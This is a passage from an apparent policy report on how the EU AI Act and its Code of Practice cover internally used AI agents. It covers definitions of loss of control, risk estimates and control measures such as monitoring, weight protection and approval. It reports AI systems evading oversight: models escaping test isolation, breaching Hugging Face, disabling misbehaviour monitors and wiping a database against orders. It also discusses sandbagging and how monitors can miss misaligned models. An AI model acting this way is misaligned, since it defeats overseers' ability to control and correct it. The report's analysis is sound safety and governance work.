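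The Commission has not endorsed the broad version of the exclusion. It told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the kind of testing OpenAI and Anthropic had done, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs updating if the exclusion covers models that break out of their tests.

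Article 2(6) also excludes systems and models "specifically developed and put into service" solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion concerns research that a model carries out, not research on the model, which Article 2(8) addresses. A general coding agent would not qualify, since its developers built it for many purposes. A model trained only to do AI research is a harder case, because the Act does not define scientific research.

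Pistillo looks for a definition of scientific research in the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates it from research aimed at products. Under that regulation, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, building a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would count as scientific research, but building a model to improve the training of the next commercial model would not. The analogy is useful but loose, because some plainly scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Still, the word "sole" in Article 2(6) makes it difficult for a company to claim the exclusion for research it intends to build into products.

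### What the Code adds for signatories

The Code mentions internal use more clearly than the Act does. Signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory's Framework must reflect the models it develops or uses as well as those it sells. An internal coding agent built on a systemic-risk model therefore belongs in the Framework even if the company does not plan to sell it. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the Framework within five business days of confirming it.

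Signatories of the Code commit to developing and using a model, as well as releasing it, only if the level of risk is acceptable. The sources of risk they consider include a model's ability to automate AI research, which matters most for models inside the company. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which they can define by training computation, by who has access, or by what the model's tools and permissions allow it to do. For control, a sensible trigger would be when an agent first gets permission to change security-critical code, though the Code does not require signatories to choose it.

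The Code sets out how providers can meet the Act's duties, but it cannot extend the Act to models the Act does not already cover. A company that believes its internal model is outside the Act can therefore argue that the Code does not cover it either. The Code's firmest deadlines also depend on release. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment at least before placing a model on the market, and must confirm its Framework no later than two weeks before that date. The yearly review of the Framework also runs from release, although a serious incident or a material change in risk can bring it forward. A signatory could therefore use a new model internally for a year with only the lighter tests it had designed itself, unless the results or an incident required more.

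### Three cases

Suppose first that the company uses the coding agent only for internal research and does not intend to release the model. While staff are still testing the agent, Article 2(8) probably keeps it outside the Act. Once engineers in Paris use it for daily work, the argument for coverage is stronger than the argument against. The company has then put its own system into service in the EU, and under the Commission's 2024 answers the exemption for internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. If all the engineers are in California and the results stay there, the argument for coverage is weak. No court has ruled on either situation, and the Commission's statement to MLex does not settle them.

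If the company releases the same model six months later, the duties certainly apply from the day of release. The Commission fairly clearly regards the preceding months as part of the same model's lifecycle, so in its view the provider should have notified it on time and managed the risks throughout. The Model Report will also cover those months, because it must describe how the company has used the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. It is unsettled whether the AI Office could penalise a lapse that happened before release, such as running the agent without adequate safeguards. The company would cite Article 2(8), perhaps adding that it had not yet decided to release the model. The Commission could cite Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development and does not depend on a recital.

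The hardest case is a model that the company never releases but whose work shapes a product sold in the EU. The answer depends largely on the word "essential". If the model checks every customer request and the product cannot run without it, the Commission's example of internal use fits well. The fit is less clear if the model wrote much of the product's code or produced training data for it, because that work was finished before the first sale. The guidelines do not define "essential for providing a product", which could cover everything needed to make the product or only what is needed to supply it. The company might also argue that engineers could have done the same work more slowly, but that argument becomes less convincing as agents take over more of the work.

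Even if the Act does not cover the unreleased model, the AI Office can address part of the problem through the duties that apply to the product, if the product is itself a model with systemic risk. The provider must deal with risks from the product's development, which would include a flaw that an internal agent planted in its training. The Model Report must also outline how the company plans to use other AI models to develop the product further over the next six months. But these duties would not cover harm that the internal agent did elsewhere, such as by copying its own weights out of the company or attacking another company's systems.

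## Describing the risk and setting an acceptable level

If the Act covers its model, a provider has to decide what losing control of the model would mean, how likely that is, and how much of the risk to accept. The Code provides a definition and a procedure, but no figure for acceptable risk. Signatories must assess loss of control, however unlikely it seems, along with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

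### What counts as loss of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mainly in how severe the outcome must be. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for Apollo Research, discuss a real case in which a coding agent wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This arguably covers the database case, because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The definition sets no minimum level of harm and does not require the loss to be permanent.

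The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with more than 100 expert contributors, sets a higher bar for loss of control. Its 2025 edition defined it as one or more AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". This excludes the wiped database, because people could still stop the agent. The definition explicitly covers several systems acting at once, whereas the Code's refers to a single model. The 2025 wording did not make clear whether cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly would count. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* settled this by requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026).

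Other researchers prefer degrees to a single bar. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They sort scenarios by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm), which gives three degrees:

- a deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain;
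- bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost;
- strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between the first two categories is at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a US government risk assessment. The wiped database would be a deviation. The scale is cruder than it looks because the researchers used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so a short disaster and a long one that cost the same would get the same rating.

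*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a definition from the Institute for Security and Technology that also covers whether the operator can return the system to "a previous safe state". If the coding agent had been planting flaws for months, the company would need an old copy of its software and a way to know that the copy was clean.

Two groups start from control theory, the study of how to keep systems within bounds. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from safety engineering. It models an organisation as a loop in which a controller acts on a process, sensors report the result and the controller adjusts. Control is lost when the system leaves its safety constraints, the bounds within which it is supposed to operate. A late alert or an overloaded reviewer could cause this even if the model had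 no bad aims and every part worked as designed. The Code's definition does not draw attention to such causes. However, the method does not address alignment, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work for AI at or above human level.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires four things: people must be able to set and change their goals, their loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work, they must have enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system must not pursue conflicting goals. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts something they depend on. The definition captures slow harms that the others miss, but it is too broad to trigger a legal duty. Chin and colleagues say that such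 losses have long been possible.

The Code's wording suits AI control better than the narrower definitions do, because a provider can learn from small failures and fix its safeguards before a large one occurs. A definition that applies only when recovery is extremely costly or impossible is more useful for planning emergency responses, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses it for that purpose. The Code also narrows its own definition by listing loss of control as a systemic risk. Under the Act, this means a risk with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale, and signatories agree to resolve doubtful cases in light of that meaning. One wiped database would therefore be a warning sign, but not in itself the risk that the provider has to keep acceptable.

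### How strong the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, published the first structured review of how good the evidence is. They looked at one kind of scenario, in which a model seeks power and actively resists correction, and left out gradual dependence on AI. From published accounts of how this might happen, they drew eight properties that would contribute to it:

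- agency, the ability to plan and act without direction;
- autonomous replication, the ability to create and maintain copies of itself;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a wrong goal that happened to produce good results in training;
- persuasion;
- reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training is scored;
- self-preservation;
- situational awareness, which includes knowing when it is in a test;
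- strategic deception.

They then selected 19 studies of these properties. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They scored each point as reasonable, doubtful or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They called a finding speculative if any score was insufficient. Otherwise, they rated the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible if most scores were doubtful, and highly plausible or highly implausible if most were reasonable, depending on whether the finding was evidence for or against the property.

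Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible. The researchers also worked out how stricter and more generous scoring would change the results:

| Property | Strict scoring | Actual scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
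| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

The results are weak mainly because of how the studies were designed. No study scored "reasonable" on whether its findings would hold in real use. Some experimenters gave the model a scenario in which harmful action was the only way to reach its goal, and others prompted it strongly or tested only one family of models. A model in such an experiment may be playing a role. "Weakly plausible" therefore describes the quality of the evidence, not probability, and Uuk and colleagues warn against reading it as "unlikely".

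The review also has weaknesses. The researchers chose studies partly for their influence. This probably favoured striking positive results, which makes the review's modest conclusion more convincing. They used AI models to look for problems in the studies and did not strictly prevent the scorers from seeing these assessments, so the three scores were not fully independent.

People who are more worried about loss of control can accept these findings and still not be reassured, for reasons that Uuk and colleagues largely give themselves. The studies tested models available up to mid-2025, and several of the properties were becoming stronger. In theory, almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, but this may only start to matter in more capable models. For the most dangerous properties, a fully realistic test might be too dangerous to run, so the evidence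 might never receive the highest grade even if the danger were real.

Some later evidence also gives more reason for concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites newer experiments on replication and resistance to shutdown, and refers to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are "an imminent concern". Bengio and colleagues report that models are distinguishing tests from real use more often, which fits poorly with the review's low rating for situational awareness. The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

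These replies show why weak evidence should not reassure anyone, but they add little to the evidence for loss of control. If nobody can safely test for a danger, its probability could be high or low. Uuk and colleagues also cite a warning that research on scheming may repeat a mistake of 1970s ape-language studies by reading human-like strategy into behaviour that has a simpler explanation. They conclude that regulators should invest in better tests, without dismissing the risk or taking resources from better-evidenced ones. This is consistent with the Code, whose recitals refer to the precautionary principle for risks that current data are too limited to assess fully. But a provider still has to estimate the risk, and the review does not give a numerical estimate.

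### From scenarios to an estimate

Under commitment 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory develops scenarios for each systemic risk, in appropriate number and detail. The Code contains no scenarios, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, wrote it as the Framework of an imaginary company, to show what one based on the Code might look like. METR does not recommend it as a model of good practice and says it does not believe the document reduces risks to acceptable levels.

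One of METR's loss-of-control scenarios resembles the case of the coding agent. A model runs much of an AI company's research and internal processes, people check little of its work, and the model has written most of the software meant to oversee it. It could then sabotage the company and plant hidden flaws in models that customers use. In other scenarios, a model copies its own weights out of the company, takes over computing power without permission, or hides what it can do until it is in use.

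The provider also considers possible sources of the risk. Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists 37 of them in three groups. These are the model's capabilities (such as planning over long periods), its propensities, or tendencies (such as resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other models), and its circumstances (such as its access to tools and computing power). Control mainly changes the circumstances, which are also the easiest of the three for a company to change. Stix and colleagues recommend concentrating on where a model is used, what it can access and what it has permission to do, because researchers do not yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities lead to loss of control.

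Under Commitment 3, the provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm in each scenario. To do this, it gathers information that is not specific to the model, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, tests the model, and traces the steps by which each scenario could lead to harm. The methods must be at least state of the art, but the provider can choose the format of the estimate. It could call the risk "moderate", combine "unlikely" with "high impact", or give ranges in percentages and euros. METR's template does not choose among these formats and gives no estimate for loss of control. This is reasonable for a template, but a company that did the same in its own risk assessment would not have met the commitment.

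### Tiers, the safety margin and the decision

Under commitment 4, the provider sets out in its Framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For loss of control, it must use measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be based on capabilities, although the provider may add propensities or risk estimates. A numerical limit on probability can therefore supplement the tiers but not replace them.

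METR has two tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the AI research tier if it succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert at least 40 hours, or if it more than doubles the speed of the company's AI research. It reaches the sabotage tier if it could undermine processes that the company's safety depends on, for instance by disabling monitoring or giving a successor model hidden goals. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so METR lists several indicators, any one of which is enough to place a model in the tier. These include succeeding 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks that require a lot of background knowledge, showing signs of concealment in written reasoning, and having superhuman ability in a field such as cybersecurity.

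METR attaches required safeguards to each tier. For instance, before a company uses a model in the sabotage tier internally, it must limit the model's permissions, monitor its reasoning and have people oversee high-stakes decisions. A company whose model had already passed this tier would have to define a higher one to meet the Code's rule. The thresholds are matters of judgement. METR's August 2025 version started the AI research tier at 8-hour projects, which had changed to 40-hour projects by November, and the Code prescribes neither figure.

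Providers use the acceptance criteria to get from a tier to a decision. In METR's example, the company compares the model's current and expected capabilities with the tiers and considers how well the available safeguards work. Internal and external teams then review the proposed decision before the people responsible for risk oversight make it. The Code also requires the provider to judge all its systemic risks together. For this, METR's August version cited an example of a numerical limit, which was a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In the November version, METR dropped the example and suggested only that a company might multiply impact by likelihood.

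The provider must apply its criteria with a safety margin that allows for three kinds of error:

- the sources of risk may change, for instance if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment may be wrong, for instance if testers failed to bring out everything the model can do;
- the safeguards may fail, or someone or something may get round them, switch them off or subvert them.

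The last two errors are especially relevant to a misaligned model, which could cause both on purpose. Neither the Code nor METR specifies how large the margin should be.

The provider may then proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or likely to become so soon, it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule is strict, but the provider chooses the level of risk that would stop it from proceeding. It must justify that level in its Framework, and the AI Office can question the justification. Even so, two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both claim to have followed the Code.

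### A worked example with invented figures

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the provider of the coding agent estimates a 1 in 500 chance per year that the agent would cause serious harm without safeguards, and will accept at most 1 in 10,000. The safeguards must then make serious harm 20 times less likely, which means preventing 95% of the cases that would otherwise happen.

The provider then adds a fivefold safety margin and aims for 1 in 50,000. The safeguards must now cut the risk 100-fold, so they must prevent 99% of cases. The general formula is:

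share to prevent = 1 − acceptable limit ÷ (margin × risk without safeguards)

With these figures, that is 1 − 0.0001 ÷ (5 × 0.002) = 0.99.

The margin has to cover all the errors in the calculation combined. If the true starting risk were five times higher, at 1 in 100, safeguards that stopped 99% of cases would leave a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the limit. The result would be the same if the starting figure were right but the safeguards stopped only 95% of cases. If both errors occurred together, the remaining risk would be 1 in 2,000, five times the limit. The provider therefore has to check both whether its safeguards stop 99% of cases and how reliable the 1 in 500 estimate is.

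### Why the starting figure is so uncertain

Engineers can often estimate how likely a part is to fail from records of similar parts. Almost no such record exists for serious harm by a misaligned model, so the provider has to estimate the probability in parts. The 1 in 500 figure might come from multiplying a 4% chance that the agent is misaligned, a 25% chance that a misaligned agent would attempt serious harm within a year, and a 20% chance that the attempt would succeed without safeguards. Testers can learn something about the last figure by measuring what the model can do, but the first two depend on the model's aims, which it may hide.

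Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that a model is aligned. Suppose that every well-aligned model passes a behaviour test, and that nine out of ten misaligned models also pass because they recognise it as a test. A pass then lowers the chance that the agent is misaligned only from 4% to about 3.6%. If just one in ten misaligned models could pass, the same result would lower that chance to about 0.4%, and the starting risk from 1 in 500 to roughly 1 in 5,000. To measure the real pass rate among misaligned models, the provider would already have to know which models are misaligned. Researchers can train models to hide an aim and see how many they catch, but such models may behave differently from one that became misaligned by accident.

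A model with hidden aims can also distort the capability figure. The Code's definition of deception includes a model noticing that it is being evaluated and deliberately doing badly, and signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods to minimise this. Even with these methods, a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that it underperformed on purpose.

An error of ten times in either direction is easy to imagine, and it changes the result a great deal:

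| True yearly risk without safeguards | Share to prevent, no margin | Share to prevent, fivefold margin | Risk left if safeguards prevent 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 90% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 95% | 99% | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 1 in 5,000 |

In the last row, the remaining risk is twice the limit even though the safeguards work as planned. The errors may also be linked, because a model that can hide its aims from testers may be better than average at getting past monitors. If the starting figure is too low, the 99% estimate may well be too high.

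The provider could avoid the least certain figure by assuming that the agent is misaligned. In the example, this raises the starting risk to 1 in 20, so with the same limit and margin the safeguards would have to prevent 99.96% of cases. This assumption fits the purpose of control, but it is demanding because it treats a 4% possibility as a certainty. Alternatively, the provider could rely mainly on capability tiers and apply each tier's safeguards whatever it believes about the model's aims. It would then not need the starting figure to decide when to strengthen safeguards, but it would still have to judge whether they were enough.

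The 99% is therefore only as reliable as the 1 in 500 it is based on, so a provider that uses such a calculation should show the range of results. This fits the Code, which requires the Model Report to name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification for going ahead would no longer hold. In this example, one such condition is a starting risk above 1 in 100.

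## Choosing control measures

A target such as preventing 99% of cases is easier to reach with several measures than with one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that limits on the coding agent's access would stop 80% of harmful attempts, a monitor would catch 80% of the rest in time, and human approval would stop 75% of what remained. Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 1%, of attempts would get through. This calculation holds only if the measures fail independently. If a single fault, such as an outage in a login system they all rely on, disabled all three in 5% of cases, about 6% of attempts would get through, and improving any one measure would hardly help. A provider therefore gains more from measures that work in different ways than from several versions of the same one.

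Five kinds of measure make up most of AI control in practice:

| Measure | What it takes in | What happens | What comes out | Main cost | Nearest provision of the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access | The files, tools and networks a task needs | The system grants those and blocks the rest | Work done inside the limits, and a log of blocked requests | Speed | Appendix 4.4 (sandboxes) |
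| Protecting the weights | Requests to read, move or run the weights | Encryption, identity checks and transfer limits | Authorised use, and a record of every copy | Engineering time, slower research | Appendices 4.2 to 4.4 |
| Monitoring | Records of actions, outputs and written reasoning | Automated reviewers and people look for signs of trouble | Alerts ranked by severity | Computing power, privacy | Measure 5.1; Measure 3.5 after release |
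| Approval | A proposed action and the reasons for it | A person or a separate system examines it before it takes effect | Approval, rejection or a request for changes | Waiting time, staff | No provision names it |
| Response | An alert | Staff or software pause the agent, undo its changes or withdraw its access | A halted agent, a repaired system and an incident record | Lost work | Measure 4.2, Appendix 4.5 |

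### Limiting what the model can reach

A coding agent fixing a bug in billing software needs a copy of the billing code, a test environment with made-up customer data and approved software libraries. It does not need the live database, the security team's code or the open internet. If the company grants only the access the task requires, the agent has fewer ways to do harm, whether it is misaligned or is aligned but makes a mistake. This also improves privacy, because the agent sees less personal data.

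The main drawback of limiting an agent's permissions is slower work. The agent stops when it needs a library that is not on the approved list, and an engineer has to decide whether to add it. Staff who tire of these interruptions tend to grant broad access and leave it in place, so permissions should expire when the task ends.

OpenAI applies its tightest limits during research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company trains its models without live internet access and uses isolated computing environments and network barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) calls this "building an offline world" and explains that research settings differ from the ones customers use because models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance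 of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them, which gave it reason to tighten its limits. OpenAI now accepts that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models, and it does not claim that its new environments are impossible to breach.

Once OpenAI's employees start using a model for work, it gets access to the internet and company systems. Most of an agent's usefulness comes from that access, so at this stage the company can limit access less and has to rely more on other measures. It can still permanently deny the coding agent access to a few things, most importantly the monitoring system. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had disabled parts of the system it uses to detect misbehaviour (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*). An agent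 should not have permission to change the software that monitors it, even when its task is to improve the company's software in general.

### Protecting the weights

If a model's weights leave the company, whoever holds them can run the model without any of the company's other safeguards. The same security measures protect the weights from a human thief and from a model that tries to copy itself out, so the Code can treat both as insider threats.

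This is the most detailed part of the Code's safety chapter. Under Appendix 4.2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories pursue six objectives for unreleased weights, each with a default technique:

- knowing where every copy is, through a secure register of devices and locations;
- preventing copies to devices the company does not manage, through access controls and alerts;
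- protecting the weights in storage and transport, through encryption of at least 256 bits;
- protecting them in temporary storage, by decrypting them only into memory that does not keep data;
- protecting them during use, through confidential computing, in which special hardware shields data while a processor works on it;
- keeping unauthorised people away from the machines, through restricted access and regular inspections.

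Appendix 4.3 adds rules for the software that connects to the weights. Signatories authorise only the programs and people that need access, check the list of who and what has access at least every six months, have new interfaces reviewed for weaknesses, and limit how much data can flow out. Limits on data flow work because a large model's weights take up so much storage. If the weights took up one terabyte and an interface let out at most one gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days, which gives a security team time to notice.

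These protections barely hinder the coding agent, which does not need to read its own weights because the model runs on separate servers and the agent receives only the output. The burden falls on the researchers and engineers who train the model and run the servers. They lose time to access requests and reviews, and fewer of them can work with the weights directly. An agent that improves the training software is a harder case, but it can usually test its changes on a small stand-in model.

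Weight protection does not stop an agent that stays inside the company from writing bad code. Its value also depends more than any other measure's on what other companies have released, and the Code reflects this by exempting models weaker than one anybody can download.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

A monitor for the coding agent uses records of the commands the agent ran, the files it changed, the text it produced and any reasoning it wrote down. The reasoning may show why the agent took an action, such as changing a permission, and sometimes reveals a plan before the agent carries it out.

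A monitor's speed matters as much as its coverage. OpenAI's March 2026 system had near-complete coverage of internal coding agents and reviewed sessions within half an hour of their end. That is fast enough to catch a flaw in code that will not be deployed for a week, but too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database or sending data to an outsider, which takes seconds.

Monitoring an agent while it works can give more warning. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, if it had been running in July. OpenAI made this estimate with hindsight, so it is weak evidence of how the system would handle something new. But it suggests that the models' written reasoning contained warning signs well before the breach, and that the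 main failure was that no monitor was reading it.

By October, OpenAI had arranged its monitoring in layers. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists them in order: activation probes, which look for warning signs in the numbers a model computes as it works; a model that reviews the session; an agent that investigates; a further automated investigation; and a human response. By November, according to EconoTimes, the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools and all activity by its most capable research models.

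Layering checks saves money when cheap checks cover every session and expensive ones cover only what the cheap checks flag. For example, using invented prices, a company with a million agent sessions a week would pay $1,000 to run a probe on all of them at a tenth of a cent each. If the probe flags 5% of sessions, having a model review those at 10 cents each adds $5,000. If that model passes on 1% of the sessions it reviews, having an agent investigate them at $5 each adds $2,500. The total is $8,500 a week, compared with $5 million for running the investigating agent on every session. However, sessions that the probe wrongly clears never reach the better checks, so the system can catch no more than the probe does. Sending a random sample of cleared sessions to the later layers helps the company find out what it is missing.

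Control measures can be expensive in practice. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system for its riskiest work adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that the company will not pass this on to customers. If such work made up a quarter of a company's computing, its total computing bill would rise by 5%. That is a lot of money for a large developer, but not much of a reason to go without the monitoring.

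Investigating an incident afterwards can also be expensive. The agents in the July incident left behind about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and about 1.2 million file fragments, so METR used AI models to help examine them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost of this model use at roughly $400,000. METR also had to ask OpenAI to raise its processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Few regulators or outside reviewers could spend so much on a single incident, which is a good reason to have the provider's own monitors sort and summarise records as they arrive.

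Monitoring an agent intrudes on the privacy of the people who use it, because sessions contain whatever employees typed and sometimes customers' data. A company can reduce the intrusion by having software scan every session so that people read only flagged passages, and by deleting uneventful sessions after a fixed period. Signatories cannot delete everything quickly, because they have to keep the information they gather about serious incidents for at least five years.

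Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two rough indicators: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some changes in model design improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI, which describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, calls both indicators imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

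A provider should still read a model's reasoning for as long as it is informative, but should not build its whole control system on it. The provider also has to be careful about how it uses a monitor's alerts, because training a model on the bad behaviour they reveal can make later instances harder to identify. The Code gives this as an example of a limitation that signatories should describe in the Model Report. The AI Office may also need to know if a model's reasoning becomes less legible to people.

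### Monitoring after release

Monitoring serves two purposes in the Code. Measure 5.1 lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard, which can prevent harm. Measure 3.5 requires post-market monitoring to gather information, which the provider uses to judge whether the risk might have become unacceptable, decide whether the Model Report needs an update, and estimate when its models will reach the next risk tier.

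Post-market monitoring runs from the day a model goes on the market until the provider retires it. The Code gives eleven examples of methods, and signatories must take them into account but need not use them all. They include user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories and social media for patterns of use. Of the eleven, privacy-preserving logging of inputs and outputs is particularly important for control, as is monitoring things that outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought.

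If a signatory runs its own AI systems on the model, it must monitor the model as part of those systems. The coding agent therefore falls under Measure 3.5 once the underlying model is on the market, even if only employees use the agent. An agent built on the next, unreleased model would not, because the measure covers only post-market monitoring. Until that model is released, the company has to rely on Measure 5.1 and the lighter tests it schedules during development, although this may be when the agent is most capable and least understood.

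Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. They do not have to give this access for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. Outside evaluators cannot watch a company's internal agent, but they may find a tendency in the released model that the company can then look for in its own records.

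### Requiring approval before consequential actions

Monitoring and response often come too late for irreversible actions. Approval makes the agent wait before acting. The agent submits its proposed action and the reason for it, and a person or a separate system allows it, refuses it or asks for changes.

Approving everything would defeat the purpose of having an agent. Suppose that the company's agents propose 2,000 code changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take about 333 hours a day, the work of some 42 full-time reviewers. If only 2% of the changes affect security-critical code, reviewing those 40 takes less than seven hours, which one person could manage. The choice of which actions count as consequential therefore matters more than almost any other part of the design. For the coding agent, a reasonable list would include:

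- changes to security-critical code or to the software that trains the next model;
- changes to permissions, including the agent's own;
- deletion of data without a recoverable copy;
- the start of a large training run;
- any transfer of data out of the company.

The list leaves out ordinary features and bug fixes, which the company can test, monitor and undo. A dishonest agent could also do some harm through those, and the company accepts this risk in exchange for speed.

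A human reviewer who sees 200 requests a day, nearly all harmless, will eventually start approving them by habit. Reviewers pay closer attention to requests that are rare, short and specific. An automated reviewer does not get bored and can answer in seconds, but it may miss the same problems as the agent if both run on the same model. A sensible compromise is to let a different model decide routine cases and send the rest to a person.

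Companies already require approval for models as a whole. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before release. Before employees use a model, the company tests whether monitors can detect its unsafe actions. Such reviews take place a few times a year. They cannot replace approval of individual actions, because a model that passes may later get a task, tool or permission that the reviewers did not anticipate.

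No provision of the Code requires approval of individual actions. The closest are the last example in Measure 5.1, on defending other safeguards against a model, and Appendix 1.3, which lists the level of human oversight as a source of risk. A signatory could therefore let its coding agent change security-critical code without anyone's approval and break no specific rule, though it would still have to justify its other safeguards. This is a strange omission, since approval is the only one of the five measures that can stop an irreversible action the agent has permission to take. It would be easy to correct in a later version.

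### Responding to alerts

An alert only prevents harm if someone acts on it. The company can respond by pausing the agent, undoing what it did or withdrawing its access, and it needs to have prepared for all three. Pausing requires a switch that works while the agent is busy. To undo changes, the company needs backups, a history of every change and a fairly good idea of when the trouble started. Withdrawing access means cancelling the agent's passwords and keys, which is quick if each agent has its own but very disruptive if many agents and employees share them.

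OpenAI says that if one of its research models reaches the internet, its system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Once someone orders a job to be halted, a system called Control Room cuts off the research model's output within 35 seconds. If a person first has to read the alert, understand it and decide whether to give that order, the delay could easily be hours, particularly at night. OpenAI also says that its most capable research models stop if Control Room itself fails, so they do not keep running unsupervised.

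An automatic pause is worthwhile when the probability that the alert is genuine exceeds the cost of the pause divided by the harm it would avert. If pausing one coding agent costs $50 in delay and a real problem would cost $1 million, a pause is worthwhile when more than one alert in 20,000 is genuine. If halting all of a company's training costs $5 million a day and could avert $1 billion of harm, the probability has to exceed 1 in 200 to justify a one-day pause. Companies can therefore let software pause single agents on slight suspicion and leave the decision to halt all training to people.

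OpenAI has also made larger pauses. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release and put its largest training run on hold, as The Next Web reports. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change of pace to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. The company also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after its monitors detected a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The second pause is better evidence for control than the first because the company was acting on an alert from its monitors.

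Appendix 4.5 of the Code requires tools that detect suspicious activity on all networks and devices, and a security team that handles the alerts and restores systems afterwards. Under Measure 4.2, the rule on unacceptable risk, the signatory may have to restrict or recall the whole model. The Code contains little about stopping one agent in the middle of a task, though an "appropriate" set of safeguards would presumably include a way to do it.

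### What was common in 2025 and what has changed

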